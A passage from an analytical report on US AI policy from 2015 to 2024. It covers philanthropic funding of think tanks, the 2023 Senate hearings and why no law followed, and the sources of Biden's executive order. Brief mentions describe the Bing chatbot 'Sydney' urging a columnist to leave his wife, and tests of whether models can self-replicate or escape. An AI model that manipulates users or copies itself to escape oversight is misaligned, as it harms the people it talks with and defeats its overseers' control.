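RAND's money came later. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* records that Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023, which Matheny used for a training programme and a research fund. Open Philanthropy gave another $10.5 million that October. Politico also reports $10 million in May for biosecurity research, while Open Philanthropy's page lists a $14 million biosecurity gift to RAND.

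| Recipient | Grants before ChatGPT | Grants in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | $101.9 million | – |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | $4.0 million |
| GovAI | about $3.0 million | $1.5 million, later raised to $3.0 million |
| Horizon and its forerunner | $2.9 million | $11.8 million |
| RAND | – | at least $26 million |

The grants made before ChatGPT's release come to about $113 million, nine tenths of it for CSET. In 2023 the same donors gave over $40 million, mostly to RAND and Horizon. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* is the source of the 2023 figure for Horizon. Funders spend more when they see a policy window open, so some of the network that journalists discovered that autumn was a response to the attention. Adding up all the grants without dating them therefore overstates how much was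 ready before the attention arrived.

For comparison, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on lobbying the federal government in 2022 (Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). The figure is only roughly comparable with CSET's $102 million, because the companies' spending covered one year and every subject they cared about, while CSET's money was meant to last through 2025 and paid for research and training. On AI alone, the philanthropists may well have been among the largest spenders.

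The British organisations were smaller. Besides GovAI, they included the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), founded at Cambridge in 2012, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank. CLTR had received more than $2.8 million from another donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, by June 2022, according to an entry on the EA Forum, a website for effective altruists. In June 2021 CLTR had published *Future proof*, a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks. CLTR, CSER, GovAI and OpenAI published a *Joint response to the UK’s Future of Compute Review*, so the British groups were working on computing power with each other and with a leading developer. The government published that review in March 2023, so the response presumably came after ChatGPT's release but before the government turned towards extreme risks.

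### The charge of undue influence

Critics accused this network of distorting policy, and the organisations denied it. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that attention to speculative dangers would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing rules would entrench the few companies able to comply. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the Blueprint, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction". RAND's spokesman replied that analysts can discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time.

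Analysts can, but it is doubtful that politicians can. Venkatasubramanian described feeling that "we get one shot and then Congress is going to stop paying attention". In Kingdon's terms, this is an advocate's view of a policy window, and in Jones and Baumgartner's, it is limited attention. If attention is that scarce, groups with different solutions are competing for it, and the better-staffed side has an advantage. Raji thought her own side, a loose alliance of civil-rights and consumer groups, was much less coordinated and had far less money. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) makes the same complaint two years later, arguing that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions.

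A second charge was conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to fellows working on subjects their funder had an interest in. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work, not an investment, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. Levine also argued that rules for frontier models would burden the richest companies and spare smaller ones. Many experts disputed this.

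The companies disagreed about licensing. Altman favoured it, but Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in June 2023 that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". His opposition counts against the critics' claim that the network existed to get licences for its friends in the industry, since Anthropic would have been one of the main beneficiaries.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the programme does not pursue particular policies, select fellows for their belief in long-term risks or direct them to particular offices. But Open Philanthropy said in a document last updated in August 2022 that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks". It also welcomed ideological diversity and said that candidates need not share any particular worldview. Zwetsloot's account and the document can both be accurate, but a programme that advertises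 its interests will probably attract people who share them, even if nobody screens the applications.

Both sides agreed that Congress had too few staff who understood the technology. That shortage makes fellows useful to senators and potentially influential, whatever their opinions. But a fellow's presence in an office doesn't show what the fellow changed. Heinrich's spokesperson said that the senator decided policy himself, and Blumenthal's would not say whether the fellow in his office was helping with the licensing plan. Drafts and emails from those offices could show whether the fellows influenced policy.

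### Why so little happened between 2015 and 2022

Officials had heard about extreme risks from AI long before 2023. In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the Obama White House concluded that concerns about superintelligent machines "should have little impact on current policy". In July 2017 Elon Musk told a meeting of American governors that AI threatened the existence of civilisation, and urged them to regulate it before it was too late. He was already famous, and his message was much the same as in 2023, but no regulation followed.

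In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (2023), the political scientist Daniel Schiff used Kingdon's concepts to study what federal officials were thinking about. He analysed 63 strategy documents from 2016 to 2020, about 2,300 pages, and labelled each relevant paragraph by the problems, solutions, events and indicators in it. He then sorted these into "traditional" ones, about matters such as economic growth, military strength and technical progress, and "transformative" ones, about social and ethical harm. For problems and solutions, he added a "hybrid" group.

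Nearly 96% of the focusing events and 84% of the indicators were traditional. Only 10 documents mentioned a transformative event, such as a scandal or a protest, although newspapers had reported self-driving car crashes and wrongful arrests based on facial recognition. Yet 57 of the 63 documents discussed ethics somewhere. Officials often named ethics as a goal, but rarely pointed to harm that AI had done as a reason to act. The most common "problem" was the need to realise AI's benefits. Five social and ethical problems, including fairness, human rights and matching AI's goals to human values, together made up only about 16% of the problems discussed.

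Schiff counted warnings by experts as traditional, so the 96% figure doesn't measure how far officials ignored people like Musk. He reports separately that the concerns of Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking are "hardly present" in the documents. He also coded all the material alone. Almost all of it comes from the executive branch, so it provides little evidence about Congress.

Schiff's later study, *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), covers Congress from 2017 to 2019. He collected 4.9 million public messages about AI on Twitter but only 1,477 from members of Congress, or less than one per member per year. Members of Congress tended to follow when the public talked more about AI in general or about its economic side, but not when the public talked more about ethics. Schiff warns that his methods give only limited evidence of cause and effect.

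The inaction by itself does little to favour any of the three accounts. A follower of Kingdon would say that officials had not recognised AI's dangers as a problem, so nobody could attach a solution to them. Baumgartner and Jones would point to a policy image of AI as innovation, which was the dominant theme in 40 of the 63 documents, against 12 for ethics. The cascade model fits too, because Musk spoke in 2017 and few people in power followed.

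Schiff offers more specific reasons for this. Officials may have found proposals that challenged the goal of innovation unacceptable, and other proposals may have seemed technically unready. NIST had written in 2019 that it was unclear whether there was enough science to set standards for AI's social and ethical effects. Agencies also interpreted broad ethical goals within their usual duties, so the highway safety agency worked on vehicle safety and did not address inequality.

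Officials could have set a compute threshold for future models in 2020 if they had been worried enough. OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 operations to train GPT-3 that year, roughly one three-hundredth of the 10^26 in Biden's order. But outside estimates put GPT-4 below 10^26 as well, and the drafters in 2023 were writing mainly for future models.

Some proposals had sponsors and still failed. Democrats in Congress introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019 and again in 2022 to make companies assess the effects of their automated decisions, and neither version came to a vote. Licences for powerful models were not adopted partly because hardly anyone was asking for them. Open Philanthropy feared early regulation in 2019, and Muehlhauser was unsure what to recommend in 2021. The advocates who later pressed hardest for rules had themselves been holding back, so they had not spent seven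 years lobbying without success.

Prepared ideas also achieved some results without public alarm. Before ChatGPT's release, Congress ordered NIST's framework, the White House published the Blueprint, and the Commerce Department restricted chip exports. The framework and the Blueprint were voluntary. The export restrictions were binding, but officials justified them by the rivalry with China, a problem they already recognised. Specialists could therefore get advice published, and could get a binding rule when it addressed an accepted national security concern, but they had not got one aimed at the dangers of powerful models themselves.

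The supply of staff and proposals grew throughout the seven years, so the period is not a clean experiment. Before 2019 there was little of either, and Musk's failure in 2017 might reflect a lack of prepared advocates as much as a lack of attention. Early 2022 and 2023 make a better comparison. In early 2022 CSET was already well funded, the first fellows were taking up their posts and NIST was circulating its drafts, yet officials began to consider licences only after ChatGPT and GPT-4. Having staff and proposals ready was therefore not sufficient. It is harder to tell from Washington whether it was necessary, because the staff were already in place there when the attention came.

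## Why did the Senate hold its May 2023 hearings, and why did no law follow?

Senators turned to AI in the spring of 2023 because chatbots had brought it to everyone's attention, including their own. At the hearings, though, most of them talked about subjects they had worked on for years, such as privacy, elections and social media's harm to children. Nearly all of them wanted Congress to regulate AI, but they disagreed about what to regulate, and no plan to license powerful models came to a vote.

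### How far attention rose

The most convenient figures are in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. The report counts the bills and records of legislative proceedings that contain the phrase "artificial intelligence".

| US Congress | Earlier years | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Bills proposed | 88 in 2022 | 181 |
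| Bills that became law | about 3 a year, 2016–2022 | 1 |
| Mentions in proceedings | about 90 a year, 2016–2022 | 240 |

The two averages are based on Stanford HAI's totals for 2016 to 2023 (23 laws and 868 mentions), minus the 2023 figures. Attention had already been growing, so mentions in 2022 were probably above the average, and the jump in 2023 was probably smaller than the table suggests.

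Members of Congress proposed 181 AI bills in 2023, twice as many as the year before, and passed fewer than usual. This is not very surprising, because a Congress lasts two years and passes many of its laws near the end. Only one or two bills in a hundred become law on any subject. At that rate, the 181 bills would have produced two or three laws by the end of 2024. Similarly, in the 128 countries where Stanford HAI looked for AI laws, the number passed fell from 39 in 2022 to 28 in 2023, while mentions of AI in 80 countries' legislatures rose from 1,247 to 2,175.

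The counting rule is loose, so a spending bill that mentions AI once counts as much as a bill to create an AI regulator, and only two of those 28 laws were mainly about AI. *Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) analysed 150 AI-related bills from the whole Congress of 2023 and 2024, fewer than Stanford HAI found in 2023 alone. Still, the number of federal proposals clearly rose, and according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*, it rose again in 2024, while the number passed stayed low.

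Figures for hearings are less complete. Chamber of Progress' *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023) covers 28 congressional hearings on AI that year. The group, which represents technology companies, looked only at 2023, so its figure doesn't show whether the number of hearings had changed.

### How the subject reached Capitol Hill

In February 2023 the *New York Times* printed on its front page a conversation between its columnist Kevin Roose and the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The chatbot called itself Sydney, declared its love for Roose and urged him to leave his wife. Anna Lenhart, then a technology policy adviser in the House of Representatives, recalled in *Welcome to Session 2 of the 118th US Congress* (2024) that she had seen journalism catch lawmakers' attention before, "but this was different". A few weeks later, many journalists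 began to report that Congress was behind on AI. Lenhart thought the truth was more complicated, since members already had dozens of relevant proposals.

Lenhart worked in the House, not the Senate, and was writing almost a year later, but her account contains two kinds of pressure. People who read the same front page on the same morning are reacting to the chatbot itself, which Kuran and Sunstein would not call a cascade. The later stories that Congress had fallen behind gave members a reason to appear active whatever they thought of the danger, which is much closer to a reputational cascade.

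Congress began educating itself about AI before Altman's appearance on 16 May, which Bloomberg Law's *AI Influencers Pound Capitol Hill Hallways to Shape Legislation* gives as the starting point. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, under its Democratic chair Gary Peters, held a hearing on AI's risks and opportunities on 8 March, as its printed record, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), confirms. That hearing came six days before OpenAI presented GPT-4 and two weeks before the pause letter, so neither can have prompted it. The Bing story might have, but Peters had sponsored a law in 2022 to train federal employees in AI, and committees usually plan their hearings weeks ahead, so he may well have held this one anyway.

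### What the senators said on 16 May

Blumenthal called the better-known hearing as chair of the Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), he opened it by playing a recording of a software clone of his voice reading remarks written by ChatGPT. He also thanked the witnesses for having met senators in private.

John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, drew out the clearest proposals by asking each witness for two or three rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Altman proposed licences, safety tests, audits by outside experts, and an agency that could take a licence away. One of his tests would check whether a model could copy itself and escape. Marcus asked for a safety review, an agency that could recall products already in use, and money for research into more trustworthy systems. Montgomery wanted companies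 to disclose their training data and their models' performance.

Lindsey Graham, another Republican, pressed them on whether AI needed a regulator like the one that licenses nuclear power plants. Altman said he would be enthusiastic about one. Montgomery did not think a new agency was necessary, and said only that some tools might "potentially" need a licence. About an hour later, she told Cory Booker, a Democrat, that she could "absolutely" imagine the need for a specialised agency. Her opposition was evidently not very firm, although she still wanted the rules to apply to uses of AI.

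Jon Ossoff asked how a law should define the models it covered. Altman answered that the easiest way would be a compute threshold, which officials would have to move as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred to define the models by dangerous capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents, but thought this would be harder. So a compute threshold was on the Senate's record more than five months before Biden put one in his executive order.

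Thirteen senators spoke in the first round. At least six of them (Blumenthal, Durbin, Graham, Coons, Padilla and Booker) cited social media as a failure that Congress or the industry should not repeat. Blumenthal said that Congress had "failed to meet the moment". Durbin recalled that the government's instinct had been to leave online platforms alone. Graham objected to Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, because it had stopped the parents of bullied children from suing. Padilla complained more narrowly that social media companies had neglected languages other than English. Marcus agreed that the country had acted too slowly, but Altman, who had more to lose from the comparison, told Amy Klobuchar that "this is not social media".

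Several senators had held these views long before ChatGPT, though they may also have been repeating one another, since Blumenthal set the theme in his opening remarks. Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn had introduced their Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022. Peter Welch said that he and Michael Bennet would reintroduce their bill from the year before to create a commission for digital platforms, and he now thought the commission should cover AI as well. In Kingdon's terms, Welch was an advocate attaching an existing solution to a new problem.

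The rest of the questioning was similar. Blackburn, from Tennessee, asked about songwriters' rights and a national privacy law. Klobuchar, who chaired the committee responsible for elections, asked about false information on polling places, then about payment for local newspapers, for which she and Kennedy already had a bill. Booker worried about the power of a few large companies. Hawley returned to the influence of Google's search results on undecided voters, which the committee had heard testimony about some three years earlier. The summary from Hawley's office, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing, Raises Concerns about Election Integrity* (2023), put elections and company liability in the headline.

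Hardly anyone at the hearing dwelt on the threat to humanity's existence, which had made headlines that spring. Blumenthal quoted Altman on it, then turned to jobs. Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume, as a hypothesis, that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone. If the senators had mainly been passing on the laboratories' alarm, they would probably have talked about this threat more. The hearing took place two weeks before the extinction statement, so it is weak evidence of whether they passed on that alarm later.

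A cascade could still explain why so many senators came. Blumenthal noted that the turnout went beyond his subcommittee, and a senator who was afraid of repeating Congress's failure to regulate social media would have attended whether or not the danger from AI seemed real. We can't tell from the transcript whether senators came out of that fear or out of curiosity. It does suggest that they were partly worried about their own record. They already saw social media as a harmful industry that Congress had failed to regulate, and they applied the same policy image to AI before AI had done comparable harm.

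### Other committees take up the subject

Peters's committee held its second AI hearing, on the government's own use of AI, at ten o'clock the same morning. The notice, *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, 2023), lists five witnesses, including the chief data scientist of the Government Accountability Office, a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho and the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho. Peters planned to discuss how AI could improve public services and what agencies should watch out for, according to *Chairman Peters Opening Statement As Prepared for Delivery* (Peters, 2023). Padilla went back and forth between the two hearings and told Blumenthal's that it was apparently "AI Day" in the Senate.

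Other committees followed. On 12 September, Blumenthal's subcommittee and a Commerce subcommittee each held a hearing on AI (Miller, *Transcript*, 2023; Senate Commerce Committee, *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*). A health subcommittee considered AI in medicine (Senate HELP Committee, *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale*). Peters had held five hearings by the end of the year (Nextgov, *Improving government capacity is key for AI deployment, experts tell Congress*, 2024).

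This spread is roughly what Baumgartner and Jones would expect once a policy image has turned negative. But there is little evidence that one committee's activity drew in the next. Peters had started ten weeks before Blumenthal, so Blumenthal's hearing cannot have drawn him in. Some of the apparent spread also came from the same senators sitting on more than one committee. Blumenthal, Hawley and Ossoff all attended Peters's September hearing as members of his committee, according to the record of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. The best sign of feedback between venues is from 25 July, when Blumenthal opened another hearing by praising the White House for the promises the companies had made the week before, as Crowell & Moring noted.

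Most committees also kept to their own subjects. In October the House Energy and Commerce Committee held its first AI hearing of the year, which its chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, described as the committee's seventh on data privacy, according to Privacy World's *Congress growing focus on AI policy* (2023). IAPP's *US House subcommittee hearing dives into privacy, AI legislative recommendations*, from an association of privacy professionals, reports that the discussion mostly returned to the need for the privacy law that she and the senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, had been trying to pass since 2022. They used AI as a new argument for that law, which fits Kingdon's account better than an explanation based on rivalry over who should control AI.

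Stanford HAI also counted mentions of AI in committee reports, which usually accompany a bill when a committee sends it to the full chamber. Senate committees produced 17 mentions in 2023, including nine from Appropriations, which decides on spending, and three from Peters's committee. The Judiciary Committee, whose hearing attracted the media coverage, does not appear in the count for 2023 or any other year since 2001.

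### From a licensing plan to a roadmap

Blumenthal's July hearing had different witnesses: the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Digital Watch's *US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023). Bengio and Amodei had both signed the extinction statement, so by then the subcommittee was listening to people whose main concern was catastrophe.

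In early September Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework. It was about a page long. Companies that developed advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body, which would run the licensing. The two senators also wanted to make clear that Section 230 did not protect AI companies. Much of this was familiar from May. Altman and Graham had both asked for an agency that could take a licence away, and Blumenthal told the hearing that he had called for the repeal of Section 230 some fifteen years earlier. (No published document connects the framework to Alstott's draft or to the Horizon fellow in Blumenthal's office.)

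The two men devoted their hearing of 12 September to the framework, and the Senate Judiciary Committee subtitled the printed record "Legislating on Artificial Intelligence". The next day Schumer opened a rival process. Lenhart reports that Schumer thought generative AI raised such new problems that the Senate needed something more innovative than public hearings. He held nine closed-door Insight Forums between September and December, with more than 150 participants from companies, universities, unions and civil-rights groups. At the first, he asked the guests, who included Musk, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg, whether the government should play a role in regulating AI, and by his account everyone raised a hand. Not raising one would have been awkward in front of the others, and the show of hands did not settle what the role should be. Hawley stayed away and complained that the Senate was taking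 advice from monopolists.

Supporters of older bills had hoped to use the same opening. According to Lenhart, they worked hard in 2023 to explain how existing proposals on privacy, competition and social media would address parts of the problem, but lawmakers "started from scratch" on AI. This is hard to explain with a simple version of Kingdon's account, because the bills were written, officials recognised the problem and advocates were pushing. Yet the advocates failed to persuade the majority leader that the old solutions fitted the new problem.

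On 15 May 2024, almost a year after Altman's testimony, Schumer and three colleagues (Heinrich, Rounds and Young) published a roadmap for AI policy. They asked committees to work out when the government should require tests before a model's release, and they supported a federal privacy law. They did not propose a licensing agency, and they left others to draft the bills. Their most specific request was for at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research and development, the sum that the National Security Commission on AI had asked for in 2021.

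The $32 billion is the clearest case in the Senate of an existing proposal being taken up when a policy window opened, because the same number would not come up twice by chance. But the commissioners had wanted to stay ahead of China, so alarm about AI helped an old plan to develop it faster. Even that plan did not receive its money.

### What Congress enacted

The Congress that sat through 2023 and 2024 passed no general law on AI and created no AI regulator. It did put some AI provisions into the defence authorisation act for 2024, the annual law that sets policy for the armed forces. Lenhart lists three:

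- a prize competition for technology that detects and watermarks AI-generated content
- a council of senior defence officials to oversee the ethical use of data and AI
- a duty for the Defense Department to assess whether the AI it uses complies with a framework for testing

These provisions mostly bind the Defense Department. Lenhart thinks they could still push the industry to develop better standards, because companies that want to sell to the government would have to meet them. That may be so, but none of the three stops a company from training or releasing a model.

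In July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved several broader bills, but none became law. One of them, the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, would have had companies certify for themselves that their most critical systems met federal standards.

### Friction, politics, disagreement or fading alarm?

Fading alarm is the easiest of the four explanations to test, and it fits the evidence poorly. Members proposed more AI bills in 2024 than in 2023, and the number of hearings grew through the summer and autumn, while the licensing plan was stalled. Lawmakers may have remained alarmed but about different things. Chamber of Progress found that they talked about a new federal agency early in 2023 and about specific harms in particular industries by the end of the year. That finding needs an independent check, because it suits technology companies and the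 group used an AI model to sort the testimony. By 2025 Congress had reversed direction and was considering a ten-year ban on state AI rules, according to the R Street Institute, but that later change cannot explain why nothing passed in 2023.

There is much better evidence that senators lacked an agreed proposal. The witnesses had disagreed in May about whether to regulate models or their uses, and *Oversight of AI*, a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn, found a general consensus that the government should regulate AI but varied views on how. The disagreement had not narrowed by the winter. Lenhart counted six bills that would require some form of label on AI-made content. Plans for a central regulator ranged from a large new agency to a 25-person bureau inside the Federal Trade Commission. Lenhart also wrote in January 2024 that proposals to make companies get approval before releasing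 a product were missing from the discussion in Congress. Blumenthal and Hawley had published one four months earlier, but it was a one-page framework, and Lenhart, who tracked bills, apparently gave it little weight.

A shortage of expertise may partly explain why no law followed. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, cites a 2016 survey in which 81% of senior congressional staff said access to good nonpartisan expertise was very important, but only 24% were very satisfied with the access they had. Blumenthal warned in May that the companies would "run circles" around any new regulator that lacked money and scientific staff.

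It is harder to show that the politics were unready, though some evidence predates the failure. In September 2023, the month Blumenthal and Hawley released their framework, Republican staff on the Senate health committee published a report arguing that a "sweeping, one-size-fits-all approach" would stifle innovation. The division did not simply follow party lines, since Hawley and Graham were Republicans who favoured a licensing agency. But Blumenthal and Hawley would have needed many more Republicans than these two, and the majority leader was running a separate process that gave licensing no special priority.

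Congress's rules create friction by raising the amount of support a bill needs. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, and then have to pass the House, which the Republicans controlled. The Kids Online Safety Act stalled there even though its sponsors had an agreed text and both parties had long shared the concern behind it. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. Friction can therefore stop a bill even when political conditions in the Senate favor it. This example doesn't show that friction stopped the licensing plan, which never got far enough for anyone to block it.

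State legislatures faced the same chatbots and headlines as Congress, and Stanford HAI counted 150 state AI proposals and 38 state AI laws in 2023. Few states have anything like the Senate's filibuster, and in most states one party controls both chambers and the governor's office. But many state bills were narrow, and Congress also passed narrow AI provisions when members attached them to a defence act that was going to pass anyway. The scope of a proposal probably mattered as much as the obstacles it faced.

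The record thus rules out fading alarm as the reason for the first year's failure, and it shows that disagreement about a law's contents came before any formal veto. But it can't distinguish friction from unready politics as the cause. Senators who expect a bill to fail have little reason to negotiate its details, so friction may have caused the lack of an agreed proposal. Nobody publicly counted votes for a plan that never became a bill. The most useful evidence would be notes from Schumer's office or the party whips on how many senators would have supported licences in the autumn of 2023.

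## Where did the October 2023 executive order get its contents?

Biden's officials wrote the order, which takes up 36 pages of the Federal Register, while senators were still arguing over what to regulate. They took most of its contents from earlier government documents, some of them published years before ChatGPT. The main exception was the duty to report on the most powerful models, which was also the heaviest demand the order made of private companies.

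### How the White House came to write it

Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff for policy, led the work on the order. He had distrusted the technology industry for years. According to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile from the week of the signing, he and a co-author called the internet "nasty, brutal, and lawless" in 2020 and wanted Congress to replace Section 230. Early in Biden's term, he wrote a list of technology problems on a card for a new adviser and put AI last. A national privacy bill failed in Congress at the end of 2022. According to the profile, this moved technology policy towards the White House, where officials had limited powers but could use them without a vote.

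In the spring of 2023 Reed invited Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, to the White House with two colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology. They told him that society had lost its first battle with AI, over social media, and that new systems would soon be able to clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Reed said the meeting strengthened a belief he already held. Around the same time Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, demonstrated ChatGPT to the president.

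In the cascade model, these two events have different effects. Biden saw the program work, which gave him some evidence of his own. Reed heard other people's opinions, but he had chosen whom to listen to, and he had helped to set up Harris's organisation in 2018. He thought at the time that the public might not be worried enough. That doesn't sound like an official following a crowd, although Reed had an obvious reason to remember it that way. He gave the profile's author two interviews around the time the White House released the order.

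At the meeting on 4 May, officials told the four company heads to come back in a month with ideas for rules. Reed's office then negotiated the first set of rules with the companies that would have to follow them, working from a list of things they might agree to. The White House announced the result on 21 July. The companies promised, among other things, to let outsiders test their systems before release, to protect unreleased model weights and to develop ways of marking AI-made content. Some critics called the promises toothless, and officials replied that this was what they could get in a month.

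The order took longer and involved far more people. Reed chaired White House meetings on AI, scheduled three times a week, and Prabhakar, the national security adviser Jake Sullivan and the economic adviser Lael Brainard regularly attended. Security officials worried about Chinese and Russian military uses of AI. Economic officials feared that foreign governments would copy American rules and use them to stifle American companies. At a cabinet meeting that summer, someone asked ChatGPT for a bioweapon, and it could not provide one.

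### Five provisions and where they came from

The best-documented provision concerns the government's own use of AI. In *Executive Order 14110* (2023), Biden told the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies' spending and management, to set minimum practices for any use of AI that affects people's rights or safety. The practices include consulting the public, checking for discrimination, telling people when AI is in use, and letting a human reconsider decisions that go against someone.

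The drafters wrote that they derived these practices from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and NIST's risk framework. Reed also connects the order to the Blueprint, whose lead author, Alondra Nelson, had worked on it under his guidance. The drafters drew on an order that Trump had signed in December 2020 for the duties of each agency's chief AI officer.

The testing guidelines have a similar history. Biden gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming the most powerful models and a generative AI companion to its risk framework (generative AI systems produce text, images or other content). Congress and the National Security Commission on AI had turned to NIST for such work before ChatGPT was released. The new work was more specific because it had to deal with biological weapons and cyberattacks. But officials were extending a programme that already had staff and a published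 method.

Biden's drafters adapted the cloud computing provisions from a rule against hackers. On 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, Trump signed an order about foreign criminals and spies who rent American servers. It covered record-keeping and the identity of customers, and it rested on a national emergency that Obama had declared in April 2015. Biden's drafters took their definitions of "foreign person" and of the cloud services from Trump's order. They added a requirement that American providers report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. This is a clear example of officials attaching an old solution to a new problem, as Kingdon described.

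The provision on synthetic DNA has even older origins. Laboratories can order custom DNA by post, and biosecurity specialists had long worried that someone would order parts of a dangerous virus. The health department published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in 2010. The order gave Biden's science office 180 days to expand existing guidance into a fuller framework, with methods for checking both the sequence and the customer. Suppliers could still ignore it, but within another 180 days agencies that funded biological research had to make their grantees buy only from suppliers who followed it. The drafters justified these measures by saying AI could substantially increase the risk of misuse.

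The reporting duty for powerful models has no such predecessor. Specialists had proposed measuring computation in 2020 and monitoring AI capabilities in 2021, but not a compulsory report from every developer above a threshold. After ChatGPT's release, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, took an early step towards it. He suggested requirements for tracking advanced computing hardware and what people used it for in his testimony to Peters's committee on 8 March, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023). The signatories of the pause letter asked for something similar two weeks later, and Anderljung and his co-authors proposed registration and reporting in July.

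None of this explains why the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that presidents have used mainly to secure supplies for national defence. The drafters therefore justified the safety reports in terms of supply, as a way to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". Matheny did not mention the act in March. Someone in or near the White House probably searched for a statute that would let a president demand this information without asking Congress, but no public document identifies that person.

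One detail of the reporting duty does point to specialists. Until NIST had written its guidelines, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run for four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of AI to influence events, and self-replication. Many people might have thought of the first two. Self-replication is a more unusual concern, and the Alignment Research Center had tested GPT-4 for something very like it before the model's release. Altman recommended such a test to the Senate in May. The idea seems to have passed from evaluators to a company and then to the government within about a year, although the dates alone do not show who told the drafters.

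### Why 10^26 operations?

OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, estimates about 2 × 10^25 operations. The threshold in Biden's order was about five times higher, so it probably covered no model that existed when he signed. Companies would have to start reporting when they trained, or planned to train, the next generation.

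RAND's Jeff Alstott used the same number in his testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023). He suggested security rules for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which he called "several times larger than any AI system made before". Biden signed the order 41 days later.

This match is weaker evidence of copying than the $32 billion in Schumer's roadmap, a figure nobody would reach independently by looking for a round number. Someone who wants a round number just above the largest existing model has few to choose from, and the next power of ten after GPT-4 is 10^26. Suppose that two people working separately would both choose it half the time, and that they would always agree if one had copied the other. The match then only doubles the odds of copying.

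The order also contains numbers that Alstott's testimony does not, including the lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. Its threshold for computing clusters was 10^20 operations per second, considerably higher than Alstott's example of a cluster with more than 10,000 advanced chips would suggest. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second at a precision common in training, so 10,000 of them could reach 10^19, a tenth of the threshold. Chips run faster at lower precision, which narrows the gap, but many clusters that Alstott wanted companies to report would still have fallen outside the order.

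### What did RAND contribute?

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had played a key part in writing the order. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, relied on that report in a letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published the following September. According to Cruz, the article said that Alstott and others at RAND had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, on safety and security. Cruz also wrote that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order. RAND's spokesperson described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

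These versions differ about how much RAND wrote, but in both, RAND sent proposals to the drafters. Another RAND researcher, Sella Nevo, defended the practice to VentureBeat, saying that RAND had advised policymakers for decades and that "it is literally what we do". He denied that a report he had helped write on protecting model weights was the source of the order's rules on the subject, because the companies had already promised in July to protect weights. That promise is on record, so it can be confirmed without trusting RAND, but it shows only that the drafters had another possible source. Alstott may have given them the same idea separately.

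Cruz went further and claimed that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations in Alstott's September testimony. He was writing less than eight weeks before a presidential election, and he described the order as part of a plan to censor Americans. Still, anyone can check the claim by comparing the order with the testimony.

| What Alstott recommended | What Biden ordered |
|---|---|
| Owners report large clusters, secure them, and identify anyone running a very large computation | Owners report large clusters; cloud providers report only foreign customers |
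| Developers of models above 10^26 operations keep them secure | Developers report what security they have |
| Independent assessors examine frontier models before, during and after training, and unsafe models can be held back | Developers report their own test results; Homeland Security advises on possible rules |
| A safe harbour lets companies and agencies share safety problems | No such protection in section 4 |
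| Suppliers of synthetic DNA and of the machines that make it check their customers | A framework includes customer checks, which research funders enforce through grants |
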